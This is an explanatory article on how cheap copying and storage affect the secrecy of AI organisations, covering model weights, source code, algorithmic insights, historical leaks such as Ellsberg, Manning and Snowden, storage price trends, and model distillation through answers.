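# How cheap copying and storage affect secrecy in AI organisations

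## What AI organisations keep secret and why information is hard to contain

Secrecy in artificial intelligence (AI) organisations is the practice of limiting who can see, use or copy the information behind AI systems. The companies that build these systems, the outside groups that test them, the firms that design their chips, and governments all practise it. Almost everything they guard is a digital file, or an idea that somebody could type into one. In 1960, a clerk stealing a large paper archive had to photograph it page by page or carry it out in boxes, so its bulk gave it some protection. An employee today can copy the same archive onto a memory card the size of a fingernail, and the owner can seldom get a leaked copy back.

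### Who holds secrets, and which ones

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold the most valuable secrets. The best known is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay Situational Awareness that "an AI model is just a large file of numbers on a server." RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported costs of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since exceeded both figures.

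Companies also guard the source code, training data and algorithmic insights used to produce the weights. Source code is the software that trains and runs the models. Training data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Companies often scrape it from public websites or buy it from commercial sellers, RAND noted, so they have less control over it. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems, such as a better way of filtering training text, and is often short enough to say aloud. RAND studied these insights separately in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) because guarding an idea is so different from guarding a file.

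Internal records such as chat messages, research notes, calendars and plans for the next model can also reveal a good deal. In 2023 an intruder compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designs its AI systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*. AI companies also hold user data, meaning the conversations people have with a chatbot and the files they upload. They keep this information secret on behalf of their users, who are the first to be hurt by a leak.

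AI organisations also keep secret findings that could help an attacker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Until everyone has moved to newer cryptography, all that can be protected is the knowledge of where the weaknesses are and how to find them.

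Other groups hold smaller collections of sensitive information. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, may see models before release, and they keep test questions that stop being useful once a model has trained on them. Safety research groups have unpublished methods and results, including some that describe how to make a model misbehave. Chip firms have their designs. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim cited the theft of data from the chip designer Nvidia by the hacking group Lapsus$, possibly the work of teenagers, and argued that states would target suppliers like Nvidia to reach AI developers or catch up with them. They also expected states to take an interest in AI governance researchers if officials came to believe that those researchers knew something strategic about systems in development.

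Governments have their own secrets and also receive other people's. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government before they told the public. This was surely right, but it meant that one more organisation had to keep the details secret.

### Three motives for secrecy

Commercial advantage is the oldest motive for secrecy. A rival that obtains a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, and one that obtains an insight can use it in every later model. Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate, listed models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and AI hardware as intellectual property that Chinese companies might acquire through hacking or insiders. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and requires no break-in. Toner also cautioned that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and that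 a policy attributing all their progress to theft would be mistaken.

A company that keeps secrets for profit will spend on secrecy only while doing so is profitable. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) quotes a post in which Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

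National security is the second motive for secrecy, and it changes both the opponent and how much delay is acceptable. Unlike a rival company, a foreign intelligence service does not have to worry about lawsuits, and it can bribe, threaten or plant staff. Scientists argued over secrecy around 1939, when the physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold results on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, while Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner places AI in that tradition and describes a tragedy of the commons. A precaution that slows one laboratory by 10 percent may hurt it against domestic rivals, but the country gains if every laboratory accepts the delay and protects its results. This argument assumes that the precautions would work and that foreign developers could not make up the difference on their own. Toner's testimony gives some reason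 to doubt the second assumption.

The third reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse by anyone who might do harm, including people with no interest in building AI. After finding the cryptographic weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They also strengthened the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help users develop new attacks. Such safeguards are rarely needed to protect a purely commercial secret, since a company normally keeps the model's weights secret while selling access to its answers. The companies still warned people who run computer systems, so that they could replace the vulnerable cryptography.

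Commercial and security reasons for secrecy can call for different decisions. A company can stop guarding a training trick once every competitor has worked it out, because keeping it secret no longer has commercial value. But a method for attacking widely used software is still dangerous when five companies know it. Measures to protect secrets from a state may include vetting staff and working in isolated buildings, which would be absurd for a secret worth three months' lead over a competitor.

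One confidentiality policy often serves all three purposes, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one a given restriction serves. CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) that OpenAI parted ways with three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The three were safety researchers, and Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that the dismissals raised questions about oversight and independent testing. Overseers may need some of the same information that a rival or an attacker would want.

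### How stealing information differs from stealing property

Unlike a stolen car, a file that a thief copies stays where it was and works as it did before. The owner is no longer the only one who has it, but nothing in the file itself shows this.

Copying can leave so little trace that the owner may never notice it. In 2024 the US Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing more than 500 confidential files containing AI trade secrets while secretly working for companies in China. Ding allegedly got past Google's data-loss-prevention systems, which are meant to stop confidential material from leaving the company, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. If that can happen at a company with Google's resources, the absence of known thefts elsewhere is only weak evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence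 of theft either. Aschenbrenner's essay quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China receives nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. Because copying can be so hard to detect, outsiders have almost no way to confirm or refute this.

A copy also works as well as the original. A thief who steals blueprints for a jet engine still has to build the engine, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. RAND explained that running them takes only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training, which the attacker may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The attacker can also run the copy without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. The value of stolen weights varies. Aschenbrenner, who is deeply alarmed about theft, conceded that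 GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much without the recipe behind them. A stolen insight stays useful for longer, but to exploit it the thief needs chips, data and capable engineers, or a buyer who has them.

Finally, anyone who has a copy can make more. The owner can sue the first thief and even recover the thief's laptop, but this doesn't remove the copies other people have already made. Once a model is public, guarding any one copy no longer keeps it secret. According to RAND, a model that ranked among the best of its day had been "irreversibly leaked" at least once by 2024, and a second incident might also qualify.

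When many people know a secret, it may well leak even if each of them is fairly trustworthy. Suppose that each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability of at least one leak among n people is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18 percent a year for ten people and 87 percent for a hundred. The 2 percent is invented, and real people differ a great deal in how careful they are.

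### The vocabulary of containment

Security specialists have long used the need-to-know rule, under which people see only the information their own work requires, however senior or curious they are. *Need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a decision by someone who already holds the information that another person requires it for official duties. Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people at the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets, while perhaps only dozens at a given laboratory needed the key details of any one breakthrough.

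A compartment is a set of information open only to a named group of people. NIST describes compartments as nonhierarchical, meaning that they cut across ranks such as "secret" and "top secret". Even an official with the highest clearance cannot see the information in a compartment without belonging to its named group.

An insider is a person or AI agent with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers only people, but it includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and people whose access has ended. It also covers accidents, such as an employee mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. The reason to add AI agents is that organisations now give them broad and often permanent permissions, and a badly governed agent can expose data without any human intending it, as a specialist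 warned in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

Exfiltration means moving information out of an organisation without permission. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) quotes a technical standard with a narrower definition, unauthorised transfer "from a system", which suggests a computer. A 2026 case shows why the wider definition is useful. US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described the hidden recorder as an effort to capture sensitive talk about the company's technology. Software that watches for large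 files leaving a network would not have detected it.

### Storing, moving and reading

People who say copying has become cheap usually mean several things at once. A thief faces three separate obstacles, and any one of them can keep a secret safe if it is large enough.

The cost of storing a copy has fallen so far that it deters hardly anyone, and this affects owners as much as thieves. An organisation that pays almost nothing to keep old messages and drafts has little reason to delete them, so thieves have more to steal.

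The time it takes to transfer a copy is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A two-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits, which takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second and nearly two days at a tenth of that speed. The weights of leading models already ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND judged that this size made unauthorised copying of them easier to monitor or prevent. A page of notes lacks this protection because it transfers in well under a thousandth of a second at one gigabit per second.

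Third, the thief has to turn the copy into something usable. Sometimes this means breaking encryption, and a thief with an encrypted archive may keep it and wait for a way to decrypt it. More often it means finding the few pages that matter among millions. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single large repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to people familiar with the company cited in AsiaOne. The repository was so dense and complicated that it may once have put off intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the main one does not contain the weights. In the recorder case, according to a court filing, the accused engineer had also used an AI tool made for OpenAI staff to find internal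 documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Searching through years of company records in this way used to take patience and some inside knowledge.

Much of the protection organisations once had was unplanned. The archive was too big to carry, the tapes were too expensive to duplicate, or nobody had a year to spend reading. The central question about secrecy in AI organisations is which secrets these obstacles used to protect, and what can replace that protection now that the obstacles have shrunk, some more than others.

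## How the cost of storing and carrying a secret fell

In September 1956 IBM announced a machine with the first commercial disk drive. The drive weighed about a ton and had to be moved by forklift, according to Mearian's history of data storage, *CW@50* (2017). Its fifty disks held five million characters, or about 3.75 megabytes, according to the Computer History Museum's *RAMAC actuator and disk stack*. IBM charged $3,200 a month for the system, equivalent to $27,482 in 2013 according to *1956 big data launching the disk storage industry* (2013). A thief who copied a full drive onto punched cards, at 80 characters a card, would have had to carry away 62,500 cards.

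### The price of a terabyte since 1956

John McCallum compiled the longest record of disk prices over years of noting the cheapest drives advertised in magazines and on the web. *First 1GB HARD DISK DRIVE* (2020) reprints his list up to September 2020. Stanford's *Memory Prices* points out that there is no equally long record for flash memory, the chips inside memory cards and solid-state drives (SSDs). Mearian gives flash prices for a few years. Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* and Tom's Hardware's *State of play* (2026) give figures for the last two years.

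The table gives the price of a terabyte (a million megabytes) at six dates. It converts each price to 2020 dollars with the US consumer price index, as Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) does for McCallum's list. The conversions for 2025 and 2026 are approximate.

| Year | Hard disk, price then | Hard disk, 2020 dollars | Flash, price then | Flash, 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
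| 1956 | $9.2 billion | $88 billion | none on sale | none on sale |
| 1990 (flash: 1991) | $5.3 million | $10 million | $50 million | $95 million |
| 2010 | $73 | $87 | $1,000 | $1,190 |
| 2017 | $25 | $26 | $260 | $275 |
| 2025 | $25 | $20 | $50 | $40 |
| 2026 | $50 | $39 | $110 | $86 |

The early figures are hypothetical, since nobody in 1956 could have bought a terabyte at any price. They are also uncertain, since McCallum lists IBM's drive at $34,500 and the museum lists it at $45,000, but a gap of that size hardly changes the rate of decline over six decades. The last two disk prices are for typical 8-terabyte drives, while the earlier ones are for the cheapest drive McCallum could find, so the last two are a little too high to compare directly with the rest.

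In constant dollars, disk prices fell by about 30 percent a year between 1956 and 2017, halving roughly every two years. The decline was about 24 percent a year up to 1990, 44 percent a year for the next two decades, and 15 percent a year from 2010 to 2017. Flash memory prices fell by about 35 percent a year between 1991 and 2025.

Some published rates of decline are higher. Mearian's article says that disk prices have dropped 41 percent a year since 1956, but the prices it gives, $2 million a gigabyte falling to 2 cents, imply about 26 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) found a tenfold fall every 4.6 years, from a long series that mixes several kinds of storage. For disks alone, the prices in the table imply a tenfold fall about every six and a half years.

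Even at the slower rate, the price of storage falls a long way in the time a secret has to last. Suppose the storage needed to copy an archive costs $1 million when the archive is created. If the price falls by 30 percent a year, the same storage costs about $28,000 after ten years and about $130 after 25 years, when the US government by default declassifies its documents. An official who filed papers in 1990 and relied on their bulk to protect them would have lost that protection long before the papers were due to be declassified.

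Storage also became much easier to carry. Mearian calculates that a 512-gigabyte memory card from 2016 holds as much as about 350,000 floppy disks from the 1990s. At around 20 grams each, the floppies would weigh seven tonnes. The card weighs a few grams and fits in a sock.

### Three leaks, from photocopier to memory card

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, had authorised access to the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret Defense Department history of American decisions about Vietnam, with 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), Ellsberg described carrying volumes past the guards in a briefcase and copying them at night, one page at a time, on a Xerox machine at a small advertising agency, starting on 1 October 1969. Police responding to a burglar alarm walked in during the copying, then left. His colleague Anthony Russo helped him, and Ellsberg's 13-year-old son sometimes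 did too.

How much Ellsberg paid in total is uncertain. At ten cents a page, a plausible price at the time, one set of the papers would have cost $700, or nearly $5,000 in 2020 dollars. At ten seconds a page, copying it would have taken more than 19 hours at the machine, spread over many nights because he had to return the originals. A second set would have cost as much again.

Paper was still cheaper than disk. If a page holds about 3,000 characters, the 7,000-page history comes to 21 megabytes. Disk storage cost $260 a megabyte in 1970, according to McCallum's list, so the disk space alone would have cost about $5,500, nearly eight times as much as the photocopies. Ellsberg would also have needed a computer and someone to type in the text.

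By 2010 storage media cost almost nothing. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 390,000 military reports from the Iraq war, 91,000 from Afghanistan, 251,287 diplomatic cables and some smaller sets of files. These counts are fairly firm because WikiLeaks, the website that received the files, later published most of them. Manning told her court-martial in February 2013 that she first copied the war reports as a backup for work, because the network was unreliable. She burned them to a rewritable disc, moved the files to a memory card from her camera, took the card home on leave and uploaded the reports in early February 2010. That spring she collected the cables over roughly two weeks with Wget, a free program that downloads pages automatically.

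The Guardian, which received the cables, reported that they came to 1.6 gigabytes of text, about 76 times as much as the Pentagon Papers by the estimate above. At the disk prices in McCallum's list for early 2010, storing this cost about 12 cents. The rewritable disc was probably the largest expense, at perhaps a dollar. In online chats that Wired published, Manning described bringing in a disc labelled as Lady Gaga's music, erasing it and writing the data over it while pretending to sing along. A music disc was a more ordinary thing to have at work than several thousand pages of cables would have been.

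Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), used even smaller media. In his memoir *Permanent Record* (2019), Snowden recalled copying files onto tiny memory cards during night shifts in Hawaii and carrying them out in his sock, in his cheek or under a square of a Rubik's Cube. Writing to the cards was slow, and he had to wait hours for them to fill. At the time, a 64-gigabyte card cost a few tens of dollars.

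The number of documents Snowden took is still disputed. The US House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had removed more than 1.5 million, after starting to download in bulk in July 2012, about ten months before he left for Hong Kong. It said they would make a stack of paper more than three miles high. Such a stack would contain nearly 50 million sheets and weigh over 200 tonnes. Snowden rejected an earlier official estimate of 1.7 million, saying it counted everything he had ever handled on a computer at work. In late 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, estimated that reporters had received between 50,000 and 200,000 documents.

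A British court case produced a firmer figure for part of the material. In August 2013 police at Heathrow Airport stopped David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, and seized an external drive. A senior British official told the High Court that the drive held about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents, and police said the encrypted data came to about 60 gigabytes. At McCallum's price for May 2013, that much disk space cost about $2.60.

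The American figures may differ so widely because they measure different things. Logs can show which files an account opened or gathered up, but those files did not necessarily leave the building or reach a journalist. At Ellsberg's trial, the prosecution could point to specific volumes of a known study, but Snowden's employer had to reconstruct the loss from its own records and argue about what they meant.

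Cheap storage explains only part of the increase from 7,000 pages to hundreds of thousands of documents. All three people had legitimate access before they copied anything, and access had widened. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies pooled far more of their information on shared networks. As a result, an army private working as a junior analyst in Iraq could read cables from embassies all over the world, which a private in 1969 could not have done even with cheap discs.

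But cheap copying did change when a leaker has to choose what matters. Each page Ellsberg copied took time and money and added to his risk, and the study was a finished work whose importance he already understood. Manning could take whole databases without reading most of the entries, and Snowden could leave much of the selection to the journalists who received the files. Someone who can take everything doesn't need to know in advance which parts matter, and this helps a thief who knows little about the subject even more than it helps an expert.

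### A leading model on a $150 drive

An AI model is a larger file than any of these collections of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has published the weights of its V4 Pro model under a licence that lets anyone copy them. According to DeepSeek's model page, the weights consist of 1.6 trillion numbers, called parameters. Most take up four bits, or half a byte, and if all of them did, they would fill 800 gigabytes. The file is roughly 890 gigabytes because some parameters take eight bits and it also contains scaling factors that turn the short numbers back into usable values.

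The model file would have filled about 237,000 of the 1956 drives, each weighing a ton. In January 1990, enough disk space for it would have cost $4.7 million. In late November 2026, some 1-terabyte SSDs sold for less than $0.15 per gigabyte, according to *The SSD crisis is being defeated* (Roach, 2026), so a drive with room for the whole model cost under $150. These are internal drives, so a thief would also want a case and a cable, or else a portable drive of the same capacity, which Engadget priced at $160 in September.

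Such a drive could clearly carry a model that a company would very much want to protect, as V4 Pro's test scores show. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) describes the official August release, which has slightly more parameters, 1.65 trillion. That release scored 87.9 on a test of work in a computer terminal, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose weights are secret, scored 88.0. On a software engineering test, V4 Pro scored 62.7 and Fable 5 scored 70.0. Newer models have since overtaken both.

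The companies with the most valuable secret weights don't publish file sizes. Some of those files may be several times larger, but that makes little difference to the cost of the drive. The DeepSeek page also offers a base version of V4 Pro, from before the later stages of training, that uses mostly eight-bit numbers. It is about 1.6 terabytes and needs a 2-terabyte drive, which Tom's Hardware found for $244 in July. A 4-terabyte drive cost $439. GPT-4's reported training cost was more than 500,000 times the price of the $150 drive.

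Buying a drive to store a model's weights is a trivial part of the cost of stealing them. Reaching the weights and moving them out unnoticed is much harder.

### Why drives became expensive again

Storage prices don't always fall. In November 2025, TechRadar's *Act now and you can grab a 4TB SSD* (2025) found large SSDs at around 5 cents a gigabyte and reported analysts' warnings that demand from AI data centres could raise prices. Prices soon rose. PC Gamer's *Unfortunately, all of that doomsaying last year was correct* (2026) reported that one 1-terabyte drive went from $66 in October to $118 in January. Hard disk prices rose by an average of 46 percent between September and January, according to Tom's Hardware's *hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent*.

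By September 2026, a typical 4-terabyte hard disk cost $240, up from $120 a year earlier, and an 8-terabyte one cost $400, up from $200, according to Engadget. Some SSD prices rose by more. Tom's Hardware followed a 2-terabyte Samsung model from a sale price of $113 in July 2025 to $363 a year later, which was slightly more than double its usual 2025 price of $176. Niall Douglas (2026), who has compared inflation-adjusted storage prices every June since 2012 in *Niall's virtual diary archives*, found that both kinds of drive had more than doubled in price in a year, returning SSDs to their 2019 level and hard disks to their 2020 level.

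SSD prices rose because companies building AI data centres need huge amounts of storage and order it years ahead. Irving Tan, chief executive of the drive maker Western Digital, told investors that "we're pretty much sold out for calendar 2026", according to Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026). The company already had long-term agreements with some customers for 2027 and 2028. It earned 89 percent of its revenue from cloud computing and 5 percent from consumers. Buyers who could no longer afford SSDs turned to hard disks, which raised hard disk prices too.

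Storage prices have jumped like this once before. In McCallum's list, the cheapest disk storage rose from 4 cents a gigabyte in October 2011 to nearly 8 cents in January 2012, after floods in Thailand damaged much of the industry's production, and did not return to 4 cents until November 2013. The present rise has a different cause and also affects flash, so the earlier recovery is a weak guide to how long this one will last. Some discounts appeared in late November 2026, but Hunt (2026) noted in *I'm sharing these 8 Black Friday SSD deals with my gaming Discord* that SSD prices had still not returned to their levels from before the AI boom.

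The price rise is painful for anyone who stores information in bulk. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages, holds around 210 petabytes (210,000 terabytes) of them and adds about 100 terabytes a day. The disks for a year's growth cost about $900,000 at $25 a terabyte and $1.8 million at $50, not counting spare copies. Archives also buy the largest drives, whose prices had gone up by as much as three times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Internet archival sites struggling to preserve the internet*. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* reported that the Internet Archive, Wikimedia (the foundation behind Wikipedia), academics and hobbyists were having trouble finding drives or were paying extremely high prices for them.

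Like a library, a spy agency that records large amounts of internet traffic pays more for every terabyte it keeps. It has more money than a library, so if the price of storage doubled, it would probably become more selective about what it stores rather than stop. Smaller groups that collect data indiscriminately, hoping some of it will be useful, would have more reason to cut back.

Higher drive prices matter little to someone stealing one valuable file, who needs only one drive. The 1-terabyte SSD that PC Gamer followed rose by $52 from October to January. Even at the $150 that would have bought a drive for V4 Pro in late November, the thief pays only $84 more than the October price, and may well own a suitable drive already. Shortages matter little too, because the thief can buy whatever model a shop has left. A stolen algorithmic insight that fits on a page of notes needs no new drive,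 since storing a page costs far less than a thousandth of a cent at 2026 prices.

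## How the size of a secret decides whether it can be contained

Falling storage prices most helped thieves who wanted large files, because carrying an idea never required much storage. AI companies have four main kinds of secret: model weights, source code, algorithmic insights and how their models behave. A large model's weights take up about 300 million times as much space as a page of notes.

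| Secret | Typical size | Where it is | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes | Servers in data centres | A working model |
| Source code | A few megabytes to a few hundred | Shared repositories and many laptops | Tools for training and running models |
| Algorithmic insight | A few sentences to a few pages | People's heads, notes, messages and code | A method that can improve every later model |
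| Behaviour | No fixed size, since it grows with each answer | In front of every customer | Material for training another model |

### Weights, code and ideas

Weights are still getting larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. A company may run a popular model on thousands of machines, but it manages all of them and sends customers only the answers. It can watch a limited number of exits for a very large file, or cap how much data can leave in a given time (an egress limit). However, Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, and expected companies to phase this out.

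A thief with the right hardware can use stolen weights almost at once. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 890-gigabyte V4 Pro. Thiergart pointed out that further training can then remove the safety precautions the developer built into the model.

Source code is far smaller than model weights, and more people have copies of it. If the software for a complete training process had 50,000 lines of 40 characters each, it would take up two megabytes, about as much as one phone photo. Even a million lines would take up only 40 megabytes. Engineers copy code to their own machines every day for their work, so a copy on a laptop is no sign of theft. Someone who steals the code learns how the company trains its models, but still has to find the chips and data and pay for the training.

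An algorithmic insight may be only a couple of lines of code. Thiergart considered insights much harder to secure than weights, and noted that leaked insights can both speed up a rival's research and help someone plan better sabotage against a company by revealing how it trains its models.

These secrets overlap. A training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and as something its developers know, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that each form is open to a different kind of theft. A company that secures its weights may therefore still lose the recipe in a conversation. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a company that loses its weights has probably lost part of the recipe too.

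### What counts as an algorithmic insight

RAND's 2026 report defines insights broadly, including both the idea behind a technique and the practical details of making it work. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public, such as the basic method for training neural networks.

Some insights are about how to train a new model, such as a better architecture or a way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make later answers more helpful. A third group makes a finished model faster, more capable or cheaper to run.

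Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect. The first is its complexity and size. One person can memorise a tuning trick, while a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to take away. The second is how many people need access to the insight for their work. A small research team may discover a technique, but the engineers who put it into the product usually have to know it too.

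The third property is the medium, meaning where the insight exists. Stealing a slide deck and drawing a fact out of an engineer over dinner require different skills and different defences. The fourth is observability, or how much outsiders can work out from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, but customers could see from OpenAI's o1 that a model can do better by reasoning at length before it answers. Several other companies released reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Once they knew the approach worked, they had good reason to spend money on rediscovering it.

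An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability, which is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. Someone who had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

An insight's shelf life is how long it gives its holder an advantage before something better replaces it or someone else finds it. RAND cited an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, an insight that cuts the computing needed by a factor of g equals 8 × log₂(g) months of ordinary progress. A technique that makes training 1.2 times as efficient puts a thief about two months ahead, and a tenfold gain puts them about 27 months ahead. These figures assume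 the average pace of 2012 to 2023. If progress is faster now, the same insights become outdated sooner.

### Some of the most valuable ideas are very short

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so companies can't assume that guarding a few bulky systems will protect their most important insights. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The mechanism's core formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, is 16 characters long. Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from a text. The formula uses Q and K to score how relevant each word is to every other word, then mixes the information in V according to those scores. Participants in RAND's research thought that an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at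 a party.

RAND drew on 20 experts in AI research and in several kinds of security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. The experts judged which methods of theft were feasible for attackers of different abilities and which protections would stop them. RAND used the gaps between those ratings to adjust its five proposed levels of security. It also reviewed published research and past cases of theft.

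Consulting experts suits a subject where victims rarely publish details, but it cannot measure the correlation between an insight's size and its importance. The experts rated ways of stealing insights, and RAND did not try to value particular insights. The transformer is also an imperfect example, because Google published it in 2017 and nobody had to steal it. Still, one extremely valuable idea that fits on a line is enough to show that size is not a reliable guide to importance.

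Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave away secrets of this kind long before storage was cheap. He was part of the British team at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. In June 1945, in Santa Fe, he gave a courier named Harry Gold notes on the plutonium bomb, including a sketch and the bomb's main dimensions. If the notes ran to ten pages of 3,000 characters each, they would have filled less than one percent of IBM's 1956 disk drive. Fuchs had worked on the design himself, so he would still have known it even if a search of his bag had turned up the notes.

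The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, largely a copy of the American one, in August 1949. It had spent much of the four years since the meeting building reactors and producing plutonium, which a sketch could not provide. In 1951 a joint committee of the US Congress estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Whoever obtains a stolen AI insight also still needs chips, data and engineers to use it.

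The next table compares how hard it was to store and send three secrets in 1990 with how hard it is now. It uses the speed of a common 1990 modem, 2,400 bits a second, and a modern connection of one gigabit a second.

| Secret | Disk space in 1990 | By modem in 1990 | Storage in 2026 | By modern connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro's weights (890 gigabytes) | $4.7 million | 94 years | One $150 drive | 2 hours |
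| A million lines of code (40 megabytes) | $210 | 37 hours | Under 1 cent | A third of a second |
| A page of notes (3 kilobytes) | 2 cents | 10 seconds | Almost nothing | Almost no time |

Cheap copying therefore made the most difference to the largest secrets. Nobody could have stolen a file the size of V4 Pro's weights over a 1990 telephone line, but for a page of notes, cheap copying saves a thief only two cents and ten seconds. Ideas also became easier to steal, indirectly, because organisations now keep so many of the messages and drafts that record them.

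### Copying a model through its answers

A company can keep its weights and methods secret and still reveal a good deal about what its model can do by selling the model's answers. Distillation makes use of this. In the strict sense, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities a "teacher" model assigns to possible next words. Asked to complete "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 97 percent and Sydney 2 percent, and the student would learn both numbers.

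Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explained that companies selling access to a model do not usually reveal enough of these probabilities for outsiders to do this. People now use "distillation" to mean a simpler method, which trains the student on the teacher's answers alone. Companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

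The developer can also reuse the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research.

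A collection of a model's answers can range in size from gigabytes to more than a terabyte. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one, according to Epoch AI. At four characters a token, that is 16 gigabytes of text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes. The upper estimate is larger than V4 Pro's weights. An egress limit that might catch stolen weights is little help here, because the company sends the answers to customers on purpose.

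A model trained this way copies its teacher only in part. Epoch AI compared R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. A small model can keep much of a narrow skill, but it loses more of the teacher's general knowledge. By contrast, someone who steals the weights file gets all of the original model's abilities.

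### The American accusations and China's reply

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said in February that others had distilled their models, and Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, added that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation.

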